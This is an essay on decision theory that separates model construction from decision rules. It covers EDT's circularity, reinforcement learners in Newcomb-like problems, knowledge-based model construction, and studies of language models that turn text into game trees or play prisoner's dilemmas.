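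Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and described a hypothesis the agent could learn, which is that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and runs only programs the predictor has enough computing power to simulate. By then, they mainly disagreed about what counts as experience. Kosoy wanted the agent's assumptions about a predictor to be learnable from observation, while Demski also wanted the agent to learn from problems it had only thought about.

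Another commenter, Chris_Leong, objected to the original argument on the grounds that someone can use a model that treats learning and choosing as separate without believing that they are. For example, calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, but someone can use it to find the volume of a sphere without believing this about space. This is a good defence of *r* for wells and garden parties, where the approximation is close, but it is weaker when the facts in the model depend on how the agent chooses.

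### The circle

EDT provides a clear example of that dependence. A participant in the 2013 LessWrong discussion described EDT's procedure like this: for each act, the agent assumes that it saw itself doing the act and updates on this by Bayes' rule. Another participant argued that this definition is circular:

1. To compare the acts, the agent needs the probability of each outcome given each act.
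2. These probabilities have to describe the agent's own situation, and so an agent that chooses by EDT.
3. An ideal Bayesian agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If it knows that it uses EDT, it therefore knows which act EDT selects.
4. But EDT selects an act only after it receives the probabilities in step 1.

In our notation, an accurate model *M* has to satisfy

*M* = *m*(*d*, *r*(*M*)),

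because the act that the rule selects is one of the facts the model describes. Updating on any other act means updating on something the agent already considers impossible.

One way out is to look for a *fixed point*, a model that remains accurate when the agent acts on it. The smoking lesion shows how delicate this can be. Suppose half the population has the lesion and everyone follows EDT, apart from occasional slips. If the slips are unrelated to the lesion, smoking is no evidence of it, so EDT recommends smoking. A model in which nearly everyone smokes is then accurate.

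Suppose instead that everyone plans not to smoke, but people with the lesion smoke by mistake 2% of the time and others 1%. Two thirds of smokers then have the lesion, and about 66% of smokers get cancer, compared with 50% of non-smokers. EDT therefore recommends the plan that the model assumes, which is not to smoke, so this model is self-consistent too. EDT's advice depends on how often each group makes these rare mistakes.

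Some problems have no fixed point for an agent that doesn't randomize. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer 2023) describes an artificial agent with two options. The first gives a reward of ½ for certain. The second gives 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent knows it will take, the other looks better. A supporter of EDT can answer that the second option's expected reward, conditional on the agent taking it, is 0. But that conditional expectation is undefined for an agent that is certain of taking the first.

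The participant who had described the procedure suggested a second way out, in which the agent assumes only "I saw myself doing X", not "EDT outputs X". Even an agent that knows every logical truth, the participant argued, can surely imagine a world that isn't actual. The critic replied that if the agent knows it uses EDT, "I saw myself doing X" implies "EDT outputs X". The agent can imagine a different world, but that isn't a Bayesian update. A CDT agent imagines one by cutting arrows. If EDT uses some other operation, its supporters have to explain how it works, just as supporters of CDT and FDT already have to explain theirs.

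The remaining option is to keep the agent ignorant of its own rule, or at least of the rule's output. Demski and Garrabrant note that this is hard for an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code, because such an agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what its code will do. Real agents can't work out everything that follows from their code. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent with limited reasoning may run into the same problem. For example, it could learn from experience how it usually chooses.

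### A learner that values acts

An agent that learns by trial and error can revise its estimates after each act instead of solving the equation for *M* in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study what such an agent can settle on when its rewards depend on both its act and its policy, which is the probability with which it chooses each act.

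In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads these probabilities but can't foresee the random choice that follows. Let *q* be the probability that the agent takes one box. On average, one-boxing pays 10*q* and two-boxing pays 10*q* + 5. The policy as a whole pays

*q* × 10*q* + (1 − *q*) × (10*q* + 5) = 5 + 5*q*,

so always taking one box is best and pays 10. Always taking both boxes pays only 5.

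These learners estimate the value of each act. The main theorem assumes that in the long run the agent almost always picks the act with the highest estimate, and that if its policy settles, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, the agent can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only acts with the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. Under any other policy, a better act would eventually have the highest estimate, and the agent would switch to it.

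Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in this version. An agent that nearly always takes one box finds that its rare experiments with two-boxing pay about 15, so it takes both more often. As *q* falls, both acts pay less, but two-boxing always pays 5 more than one-boxing. If the agent stopped experimenting, it could keep taking one box because it would never discover the extra 5.

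This contradicts Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learning algorithm will take one box, and Finnveden's suggestion, in reply to her, that learners with no explicit model of the world follow EDT's policy in most or all situations. Their claims are much more plausible if the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. Bell and colleagues note that the problem can then be treated as an ordinary one, in which rewards depend only on the act. Kosoy had remarked in the thread that an agent would find it hard to discover that a predictor responds to its probabilities.

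A similar problem could arise with self-driving cars. Suppose a manufacturer runs an experiment in which a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving may do well in this experiment. But if the manufacturer then makes every car careful, and drivers learn that they can safely cut in front of these cars, careful driving will do worse than it did in the experiment. The experiment correctly measured the effect of the act of driving carefully on a given day, but the manufacturer needed to know the effect of a policy of always driving carefully.

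Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy. This fixed point need not be unique. For example, suppose an agent plays against an opponent that copies its probabilities, and gets 2 when both choose *a*, 1 when both choose *b* and 0 otherwise. There are then three ratifiable policies: always *a*, always *b*, and *a* with probability ⅓. The agent also may not reach a ratifiable policy. In *Death in Damascus*, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will be in, and the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. An agent that usually picks whichever city currently looks better, and only occasionally tries the other, can never settle on that policy.

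These results give Kosoy's objection more support than her own example did. Two agents in the same environment can learn different values for the same act because they choose differently. An agent that nearly always takes one box learns that two-boxing yields a reward of about 15, while an agent that nearly always takes both learns that two-boxing yields about 5. So we can't change the rule while holding the learned model fixed. The designer also has to decide what the agent assigns values to. Bell and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, learners that assign values to whole policies usually converged on the policy with the highest expected utility by EDT's standard.

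A recent experiment with Kosoy's approach does not test her claim about learning Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that develops the idea of judging incomplete models by their guarantees. With $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, the agent takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. But the programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy, so in this experiment "there is nothing to be learned".

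The agent did learn in another experiment, where the more rewarding of two options was sometimes a trap. When traps were common, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 9.6, compared with about 610 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that expected traps to be rare. When traps were rare, preparing for the worst left the infra-Bayesian agent with a shortfall of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations.

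### Choosing without a model

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer drop the separate model. Their agent faces a sequence of problems, each a finite list of options written in some language. For each problem, the agent picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't pick, so nobody has to specify what would have happened if it had picked them.

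The agent considers a set of *hypotheses*. Each recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent makes an estimate of its own. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates aren't higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total promised.

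The theory also comes with a method for building such an agent, in which hypotheses bid in an auction for each decision. The winner pays the reward it predicted and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that overestimates its rewards runs out of money. Small allowances let it bid again later.

The main result for Newcomb's problem applies when every round has an option that pays at least *L* whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can easily identify this option and calculate *L*. The agent's average reward will then eventually be at least the average of *L*. If we scale the payoffs to fit between 0 and 1 and make the predictor infallible, one-boxing always pays about 0.999 and two-boxing about 0.001. One-boxing therefore always pays what the hypothesis "take one box and expect 0.999" predicts, so the agent can't keep rejecting that hypothesis. As a result, the fraction of rounds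 in which the agent takes both boxes approaches zero.

For the same reason, the agent takes the certain ½ in the problem that had no fixed point. It doesn't have to predict its own choice there, because a hypothesis only has to be right about the reward when the agent follows that hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their agents usually side with EDT in simple Newcomb-like problems. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has given a formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities that EDT needs in such problems.

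This result doesn't conflict with the theorem about ratifiable policies, because the predictors are different. One predictor foresees the agent's actual choice, so an agent that experiments with two-boxing finds the opaque box empty. The other knows only that two-boxing is unlikely, so the agent usually finds the box full.

The theory shows that a procedure can choose sensibly without building a model and then passing it to a rule. A hypothesis combines a recommendation with a forecast, with no graph or table between them that we could give to CDT or EDT. But the agent still receives its options as a list and its rewards as numbers, so somebody has already done part of the modelling. The guarantees also concern long-run averages, so they don't cover a woman who will see the boxes only once.

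Another theorem shows that when two agents that meet the conditions play a game against each other, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, these patterns include mutual cooperation, but also ones in which the players nearly always defect. So even a theory that includes the learning may not determine what its agents do.

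### Advice and design

A 2026 LessWrong essay distinguishes two uses of a decision theory. As *advice*, a theory takes a list of acts and someone's *subjective state*, which contains her probabilities, utilities and perhaps causal beliefs, and recommends one of the acts. As *design*, a theory supplies a decision procedure that we put into a situation to see how well it performs. A decision problem is then a function that takes a procedure and returns what happens and how good that is. The problem can call the procedure several times, as a predictor would, but can't read its source code.

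*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines environments in a similar way. These environments can run copies of the agent to determine how it would behave if its history had been different. One, for instance, tests what the agent would do if all its past rewards had been zero.

This suggests that the two readings of a decision theory are answers to different questions. An adviser can take the client's beliefs as given and apply *r*, but a designer has no client with beliefs, so she also has to decide how the machine will form its beliefs.

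The essay calls a decision problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs given to the procedure match what happens when the procedure faces the problem. The smoking lesion isn't calibrated for CDT, because if everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke and the statistics in the story would be false. According to the essay, it is unfair to misinform a procedure and then blame it for a bad choice, so many of the stories that philosophers use as counterexamples need checking before they count against a theory.

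Calibration deals with the circularity by checking a model after the agent has acted on it, but it doesn't produce the model. The essay defines a decision procedure as something that takes a subjective state and a list of acts and returns an act, so it is still *r*. Whoever invents the problem supplies the subjective state. The essay treats this as a simplification, and says that anyone who drops calibration should replace it with guarantees about what the agent can learn. A designer who wants to build the machine would need such guarantees anyway.

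The standard of calibration can also favour one theory over another. The essay proposes two standards. The first lets a predictor ask what the agent would do if it saw a full box, even if no full box ever appears, which favours updateless theories. The second requires an agent that sees a full box to allow that the agent itself may exist only in the predictor's imagination, which favours updateful theories. The author prefers the first standard because it seems more general, but acknowledges a drawback. An updateless procedure also needs a prior, which the designer has to build in because the decision problem doesn't supply one.

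So the distinction between advice and design explains why a decision analyst can be satisfied with *r* while someone building a learning agent can't, but it resolves only part of the disagreement. The woman in front of the boxes may ask an adviser whether her choice is evidence about the prediction, or whether she should treat it as determining the prediction. An adviser who only applies *r* to her existing beliefs can't help her answer. And if Kosoy is right about what models mean, an adviser who receives a finished graph still needs to know how its author chose the arrows, because an arrow from the act to the prediction may represent a claim about physics or only a pattern in past rewards.

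Designers also disagree about whether the parts should be separate. They could build one module that learns and another that chooses, then test the combination, or they could use agents like those of Oesterheld and colleagues, which have no such division. Sometimes the division is between two parties, as in Oesterheld (2019), where an agent tries to maximize a score that an overseer bases on the expected utility of the agent's act. The agent's behaviour then depends on both the decision theory it uses to maximize its score and the one the overseer uses to calculate expected utility. Which of the two describes that behaviour varies with the situation, so a designer who specifies only the agent's own rule may not know which theory the agent will act on.

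## Models built automatically from text

In most of the proposals so far, a person builds the model. Even the learning agents of Oesterheld and colleagues receive their options as a finished list. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to automate this work, and language models now let computers start from ordinary prose. (A *language model*, such as GPT-4, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. "Model" on its own will still mean a formal model.) When a single program takes in a description and returns an act, we may no longer need to ask where model construction ends and the decision theory begins.

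### Assembling a model from rules

*From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) describes systems that build a new decision model for each case. In one example, an airline receives a report of smoke from an engine and must decide whether to replace the engine or repair it on the plane. An analyst could draw a graph for this decision, but its probabilities would depend on the time until departure, the spare parts at that airport, the age of the aircraft and many other factors. These factors are constant in a single case, so the analyst can account for them when setting the probabilities. A system that advises on many cases would need a variable for each factor, and its designers can't list every relevant factor in advance.

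The alternative is *knowledge-based model construction*. The designers store general rules, and for each case a program assembles a model from the rules that bear on it. One such program, ALTERID, uses three kinds of rule:

- Deterministic rules state what certainly follows from what.
- Probabilistic rules give the probability of one thing given others.
- Informational rules mark something as under the decision-maker's control, and list what she will know when she chooses.

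For instance, this probabilistic rule applies to aircraft of type DC-10:

| | Heavy smoke | Moderate smoke | No smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing fault | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| No bearing fault | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

To get advice, the user names a quantity to optimize, such as cost. ALTERID works backwards through the rules to find whatever influences that quantity, stopping at known facts and at events with a prior probability. It also works forwards from each item on this chain to find facts that could be evidence.

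Suppose the cost depends on whether the bearing is faulty and on whether the crew replaces or repairs the engine. Working backwards from the cost leads to the fault and the crew's decision, and working forwards from the fault leads to the smoke report. Suppose 2% of bearings are faulty, replacing the engine costs 10, and attempting a repair costs 2 if the bearing is sound and 20 if it is faulty. After a report of heavy smoke, the probability of a fault is (0.02 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.60. A repair then has an expected cost of about 12.9, so ALTERID would recommend replacing the engine. After a report of moderate smoke, the probability of a fault is about 0.04 and a repair has an expected cost of about 2.7, so ALTERID would recommend a repair.

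Wellman and colleagues' diagram of such systems shows the user supplying a "problem description", but in ALTERID this description is a query in a formal language. The designers have already marked "replace or repair" as a decision and written the rules that connect faults with smoke and cost. In our notation, they have written the background knowledge *k* in advance, and *m* selects from it.

Stored rules don't supply every probability a model needs. A doctor may know how often jaundice causes yellow skin and how often a certain liver disease does, but not how often patients with both conditions have it. FRAIL3, a language for writing such rules, lets its user fill the gap with an assumption called *noisy-OR*, which treats the two causes as acting independently. If they produce the symptom with probabilities *p* and *q*, then together they produce it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. With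 0.8 and 0.5, this gives 0.9. The assumption may be false, but the person who wrote the rules chose it, and a critic can find it in the rules.

Leaving things out is harder, because in medicine almost any event could conceivably be connected to any other. SUDO-PLANNER, which plans medical treatment, therefore starts with a very coarse model and adds detail. For a patient with an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) in the abdomen, it starts with a single link, meaning that a larger aneurysm is worse for the patient. It replaces this link with a chain through the risk of rupture, then searches backwards from rupture for anything that affects it and finds surgical repair. SUDO-PLANNER uses only the direction of each influence, without numbers, but this may be enough to recommend a policy such as operating on aneurysms above some size.

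SUDO-PLANNER's rules can also conflict. One general rule links repairing blood vessels with a higher risk of stroke, although one such operation lowers the risk. SUDO-PLANNER uses the more specific rule, but if its rules conflicted about the overall value to the patient, it would produce contradictory recommendations. Wellman and colleagues thought none of these systems was ready for routine use. They added that nobody had really tested whether people could write sets of rules broad enough for practical work.

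### GPT-4 plans a party

Three decades later, the forum post *Decision Theory with the Magic Parts Highlighted* argued that language models had solved the problem. The post identifies three steps in planning a party that people perform without being able to explain how:

- dividing the situation into a manageable list of options and outcomes
- assigning utilities to the outcomes
- assigning probabilities to them

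The post calls the three steps before the final arithmetic "magic" because nobody had written an algorithm that performed them reliably. Attempts to build one out of logic and decision theory kept requiring further rules about how to use the rules. The post claims that GPT-4 can perform all three steps about as well as a human.

A reader then posted GPT-4's analysis of the party, which a host can hold indoors, outdoors or on a covered porch. GPT-4's first decision tree starts with the question "Will it rain?" and puts the party indoors if it will and outdoors if it won't. This would suit a host who learns the weather before choosing, but the host in the story has to choose first. Another reader had already pointed out that deciding whether the choice or the weather comes first is also a hidden step.

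GPT-4 then gave formulas for expected value. Let *p* be the probability of rain. The value of an outdoor party is 1.4 × (1 − *p*), which leaves out what happens to an outdoor party if it rains. The formula also adds the party's "cost" to its "enjoyment", with a stipulation that higher numbers are better for both. With GPT-4's figure of a 10% chance that rain ruins a party on the porch, its first formula for the porch comes to 2.75*p*. GPT-4 then made an algebra mistake when simplifying this formula, and the result comes to 1.36*p*. If *p* is 0.5, an outdoor party is worth 0.7, while the porch is worth about 1.38 on the first formula and 0.68 on the second, so the mistake changes the recommendation from the porch to an outdoor party.

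The errors in the tree and in the treatment of cost are faults in *m*, while the algebra error is a fault in *r*, the one part that the post described as free of magic. We can tell these faults apart because GPT-4 wrote out its steps. A single answer from 2023 is poor evidence about newer language models, which make far fewer mistakes in algebra.

One commenter thought the post had missed the largest unexplained step. Classical decision theory assumes that an agent is separate from its environment and that the environment can't predict or alter the agent. The commenter thought that defining an agent without this assumption was much harder than explaining where probabilities come from, and that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion were among the resulting difficulties. A host planning a party doesn't face these difficulties, because her garden can't predict her decisions, so a good party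 plan would not show that GPT-4 could handle them.

### From a paragraph to a game tree

A designer can have a language model build only the formal model and leave the solution to ordinary software. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) describes such a system, called GameInterpreter. It takes a description of a *game*, a situation where each player's result depends on what the others do, and produces a *game tree*, which shows who moves when, what they know, and what each player gets at the end.

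One of their descriptions concerns two firms. Firm 1 has a monopoly, and Firm 2 can enter its market or stay out. If Firm 2 enters, Firm 1 can fight or accommodate it. Firm 1 earns more if Firm 2 stays out. If Firm 1 accommodates, both firms earn the same, and if it fights, Firm 2 earns more than Firm 1. GameInterpreter turns this into a tree as follows:

1. The language model looks for places where a player doesn't know what happened earlier. There are none here, since Firm 1 knows whether Firm 2 has entered.
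2. The language model writes computer code for the tree. Firm 2 moves first, Firm 1 moves if Firm 2 enters, and each of the three endings has a payoff for each firm.
3. If the code produces an error, the system sends the error message back to the language model, which gets up to three attempts to fix the code.

Gambit, an established program for game theory, can then find the *equilibria* of the tree, in which no player would gain by changing only her own plan. Suppose the language model has chosen these payoffs:

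| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Firm 2 enters, Firm 1 accommodates | 4 | 4 |
| Firm 2 enters, Firm 1 fights | 1 | 2 |

In the table built from the text, Firm 2 gets 4 or 2 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it should enter. But the text doesn't specify what Firm 2 earns if it stays out. The description also fits a table with 5 in place of the 0, since Firm 2 might be able to earn 5 by investing its money elsewhere. In that case, it should stay out whatever Firm 1 does.

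Deng and colleagues recognize that a description can fit a family of games. They count a generated tree as correct if it belongs to the family, so they would accept either table. GameInterpreter, using the language model GPT-4o, generated five trees from this description, and all five were correct. They didn't test the trees' equilibria, so we can't infer that Firm 2 would get the same advice from all five.

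### Models that run and models that match

Deng and colleagues tested GameInterpreter on 18 games, including simplified forms of poker and tic-tac-toe. They generated five trees for each game with each of three language models and checked the trees by hand:

| Language model | Games right at least once | Games right all five times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 11 |

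The search for hidden information accounted for much of this success. In eleven of the games, a player doesn't know something that happened earlier. GPT-4o produced at least one correct tree for all eleven with the search, but for only two without it, even though it could still correct its code after error messages.

Error messages can't reveal this kind of mistake. In one of the games, Alexis and Beverley choose at the same time between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Each wants company, but Alexis prefers Bach and Beverley prefers Stravinsky. A game tree has to put one choice first, so the code needs a command specifying that Beverley doesn't know what Alexis chose. Without the command, the code still runs, but it describes a game in which Beverley sees Alexis's choice. Alexis can then choose Bach and rely on Beverley to follow. Gambit would correctly solve this game instead of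 the intended one.

The same gap appears with much newer language models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn descriptions into formal models that list players, states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and what each player observes. They compared the results for nine games with reference models they had written. Each language model attempted each of these games three times, producing 135 formal models in total. Of these, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly, even allowing for different names and orderings. The average structural match was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

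In these games, the language models usually added structure. One description allowed bids at only two levels, but a model from Claude Opus 5 used four and had 101 states. A planner using that model would consider strategies that don't exist in the game as described. When the descriptions were more open-ended, covering matters such as scarce resources or conflicts of authority, four of the five language models tended to leave structure out. GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least one player a choice between actions in only 1 of 11 valid models for these situations, while Claude Opus 5 did so in all 11. A model in which no player has a choice can pass the mechanical checks, but a decision rule can't be usefully applied to it.

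A low structural score doesn't prove that a model is bad, because the comparison penalizes splitting one state into two, which may be harmless. As a control, Djaffal and colleagues wrote their own models for ten toy cases. All ten passed every check, but one scored only 0.68 for structural match. All five language models also scored poorly on some of the same games, which Djaffal and colleagues take as a sign that those descriptions allow several reasonable models. They didn't measure whether the differences changed anyone's plan, so the 28 exact matches indicate how rarely the language models reproduced a particular model, not how often they would have led someone to a bad decision.

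A similar gap can exist in logic. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) asks whether a successful proof rests on a faithful translation when the language model also writes the axioms. If those axioms are wrong, a valid proof may still fail to answer the original question.

### The same situation in other words

People choose differently when someone rewords their options, and language models might likewise build different models when someone rewords a problem. The largest relevant test uses 112 descriptions from *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024). Almost all of them are versions of five classic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each game has eleven descriptions with numerical payoffs and eleven without. Each set of eleven contains a standard description and ten retellings by GPT-4o as different real-life situations.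 A good model builder should produce the same structure from every version of a game, just as a good decision rule should treat decisions about an oil well and a garden party alike if the numbers are the same.

Mensfelt and colleagues' system, which translates descriptions into logic programs, made errors on three of the five games. GameInterpreter translated all 112 descriptions correctly, 102 on the first attempt and 10 on the second. This is good evidence that it can recognize small games under different stories. But the test allowed up to five attempts and stopped at the first success, so someone had to judge whether each tree was correct. A tree again counted as correct if it merely fitted its own description. Two retellings of the same game that gave no numbers could therefore produce trees with different payoffs, and so different advice, and both trees would pass.

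Djaffal and colleagues made a smaller change by describing 14 situations with and without the name of the country. The rest of the text stayed the same, but the country may be relevant, so this isn't a pure rewording. Naming the country reduced the structural match for four of the five language models, while the results of an automatic checklist of the formal model's content hardly changed. In one workplace scenario, Llama 3.3 produced a formal model with 8 states when the text named India and one with 16 states when it placed the scenario among Native Americans in the United States.

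The label may not have caused that difference, because Djaffal and colleagues generated only one model for each version, and their other experiments often gave different models for the same prompt. They don't claim to have established bias. Errors in the analysis can also look like effects of wording. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) retracts a framing effect reported in its first release, because the effect came from a zero that the analysis had silently introduced.

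### Printing the background knowledge

GameInterpreter works from descriptions that contain most of the rules, but everyday descriptions omit much more. Suppose a friend mentions that Elaine and Alice won a canoe race even though Elaine had an old oar. Listeners may conclude that Elaine tried hard, because they know that equipment, strength and effort all affect speed.

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a system that supplies such knowledge. They intended it as an account of how people think, but it also resembles an automatic version of *m*(*d*, *k*):

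1. A language model translates the observations and questions into fragments of code.
2. It writes out relevant background knowledge in English, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. It lists which variables depend on which others, and so draws a graph.
4. It writes a *probabilistic program*, which is code that represents uncertain quantities and how they influence one another.
5. Standard inference software runs the program and answers the questions.

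At the first three stages, the language model also scores several candidates, and the system keeps the best. The finished program only has to run and return an answer.

Wong and colleagues compared the system with people who read short stories about sports. In one experiment, the stories explained how the relevant factors interact. In another, readers had to work this out. In a third, other participants had added details to the stories, such as injuries. The system's answers fitted people's judgements better than those of the same language model, Llama 3.1, whether that model answered directly or reasoned in writing first. The system generally agreed with people about as closely as one half of the human participants agreed with the other half.

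This suggests that building an explicit model can improve on asking the language model directly, but the test measured resemblance to people, not accuracy. The system also returns only probabilities. Someone would have to add options, utilities and a decision rule before it could choose an act.

The system improves in one way on the discussion of common sense between Shpitser and the defender of EDT, by printing the part of *k* that it uses, so a reader can object to a particular sentence or arrow. It doesn't explain why the language model produced that sentence instead of another.

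### Answers without a visible model

A language model can also read a problem and name an act without writing down a formal model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar each model was to its opponent. The researchers collected ten answers for each setting.

Without a score, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine models defected at 0% and cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

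Their written reasoning suggests they interpreted the score in different ways. Some treated the opponent as a separate decision-maker whose choice they couldn't influence, and defected even at 100%, as CDT recommends. Others treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice. They then had to assume what the opponent would do otherwise. Most often they assumed it would defect, but a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did.

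This assumption can determine which choice is recommended. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let *b* be the probability that the opponent makes the same choice.

- If the opponent otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 3*b* and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is better when *b* is above 1/3.
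- If the opponent otherwise does the opposite, cooperating is still worth 3*b*, but defecting is worth *b* + 5(1 − *b*) = 5 − 4*b*. Cooperating is better only when *b* is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

At a score of 50%, two agents could both apply EDT's rule and choose different acts, because the prompt doesn't specify which assumption to make.

The prompt's wording also affected cooperation. Some language models cooperated much less when Kundu and colleagues presented the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Three cooperated at least some of the time when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on three language models that received the same prompt for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One cooperated, one defected, and one cooperated until the final round and then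 defected.

The written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not be the model that produced the act. In the comments on the 2023 post, its author admitted that GPT-4 could give plausible reasons for its choices without real insight into them, and a commenter replied that people often do the same. Researchers can also examine the network's internal states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies how these states represent a game, separately from the moves the language models make, so it doesn't have to rely on the models' explanations.

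Another approach is to give language models questionnaires about Newcomb-like problems. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable language models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. They credit Oesterheld and others with first establishing this trend in 2025. But a language model can favour EDT when asked about it and still not follow EDT's rule in a game.

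### One function or two

The best argument that the distinction between model and rule has disappeared comes from systems that answer directly. The designers of such a system built one function from descriptions to acts, *f*, and never specified an *m* or an *r*. We can always invent them afterwards. For instance, let *m*(*d*) be a model that gives *f*(*d*) a utility of 1 and every other act 0, and let *r* be the rule of maximizing expected utility. Together they reproduce every answer the system gives, however foolish.

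Even when the invented models are less artificial, the same choice can fit different decision theories, so a system's choices alone can't show which theory it follows. GPT-5.4 mini might defect at a score of 100% because it applies CDT. But an agent that applied EDT would also defect if it thought the score was no evidence about its opponent's choice in this game.

Even so, a program that turns text into acts isn't automatically a decision theory, just as a list of verdicts on Shpitser's examples wasn't one. Unlike the list, a language model can handle new stories, but Shpitser couldn't follow the model's billions of calculations step by step.

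Systems such as GameInterpreter still separate the model from the method for solving it, because the game tree is its own file. If the command about Beverley's knowledge is missing, we can add it and rerun Gambit without changing Gambit. We can also keep the tree and solve it with a different method. Wong and colleagues ran the same kind of inference on programs they had written by hand, so apart from sampling error, any difference between those answers and their system's must come from how each program models the sport. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) makes a similar separation by hand, using equations to represent a decision problem, with one variable for the agent's own model of the situation and another for the decision theory the agent follows.

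Separate files let us trace an error only if we can recognize a wrong model. The rules of poker provide a standard for judging a model, and so does the description of Alexis and Beverley. But Djaffal and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic situations have no unique correct model. In those cases, we can find which part of the model led to the act but still disagree about whether that part is a mistake.

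In such cases, it is more accurate to say that the disagreement has moved into the program that generates the model. We can state this exactly using Deng and colleagues' idea of a family of games. Let *F*(*d*) be the set of models that fit a description *d*. If the rule *r* selects the same act for every model in *F*(*d*), the description settles what to do. If the acts differ, what to do depends on which model the generator picks. For Firm 2, it depended on a number that the generator chose and the text never mentioned.

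For other descriptions, the recommendation would depend on the game's structure. Suppose GameInterpreter received the story of the prisoner's dilemma between twins with the same source code, which doesn't specify whether the twins count as two players or one. If it modeled them as two players, mutual defection would be the only equilibrium Gambit found. But it could also model them as one player who moves twice and doesn't know which move she is making. (One of Deng and colleagues' test games, about an absent-minded driver, already has this structure.) With the payoffs above, that player gets 3 + 3 if she always cooperates and 1 + 1 if she always defects. Randomizing gives her less than 6, so she should cooperate.

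A generator has the same freedom with Newcomb's problem. If it followed Wong and colleagues' third step, it would have to list what depends on what, and if it drew an arrow from the act to the prediction, CDT's usual rule would recommend one-boxing. It could also represent the predictor as a program that simulates the player. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that CDT then recommends one-boxing too, if a simulated player would be conscious and couldn't tell that she was simulated. A user who saw only the recommendation might attribute the change from two-boxing to CDT rather than to the generator's model.

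Unlike a philosopher's choice of graph, this choice may not have been deliberate. With ALTERID, a critic can look up the rule that produced an arrow and ask whoever wrote the rule to justify it. With a language model, the arrow may depend on the model's training, the examples in the prompt or chance. Printing the graph shows a critic the arrow but not a reason for it.

One precaution is to generate many models from the same description and apply the same rule to each. If they all lead to the same act, the user has less need to choose between them. If they don't, the system can ask her about the detail that changes the result, as a decision analyst would. But models from one generator may share an assumption. A hundred trees could all give Firm 2 a payoff of 0 for staying out and lead to the same act, so the system wouldn't ask whether that payoff is right, which is the question Firm 2 most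 needs to answer.
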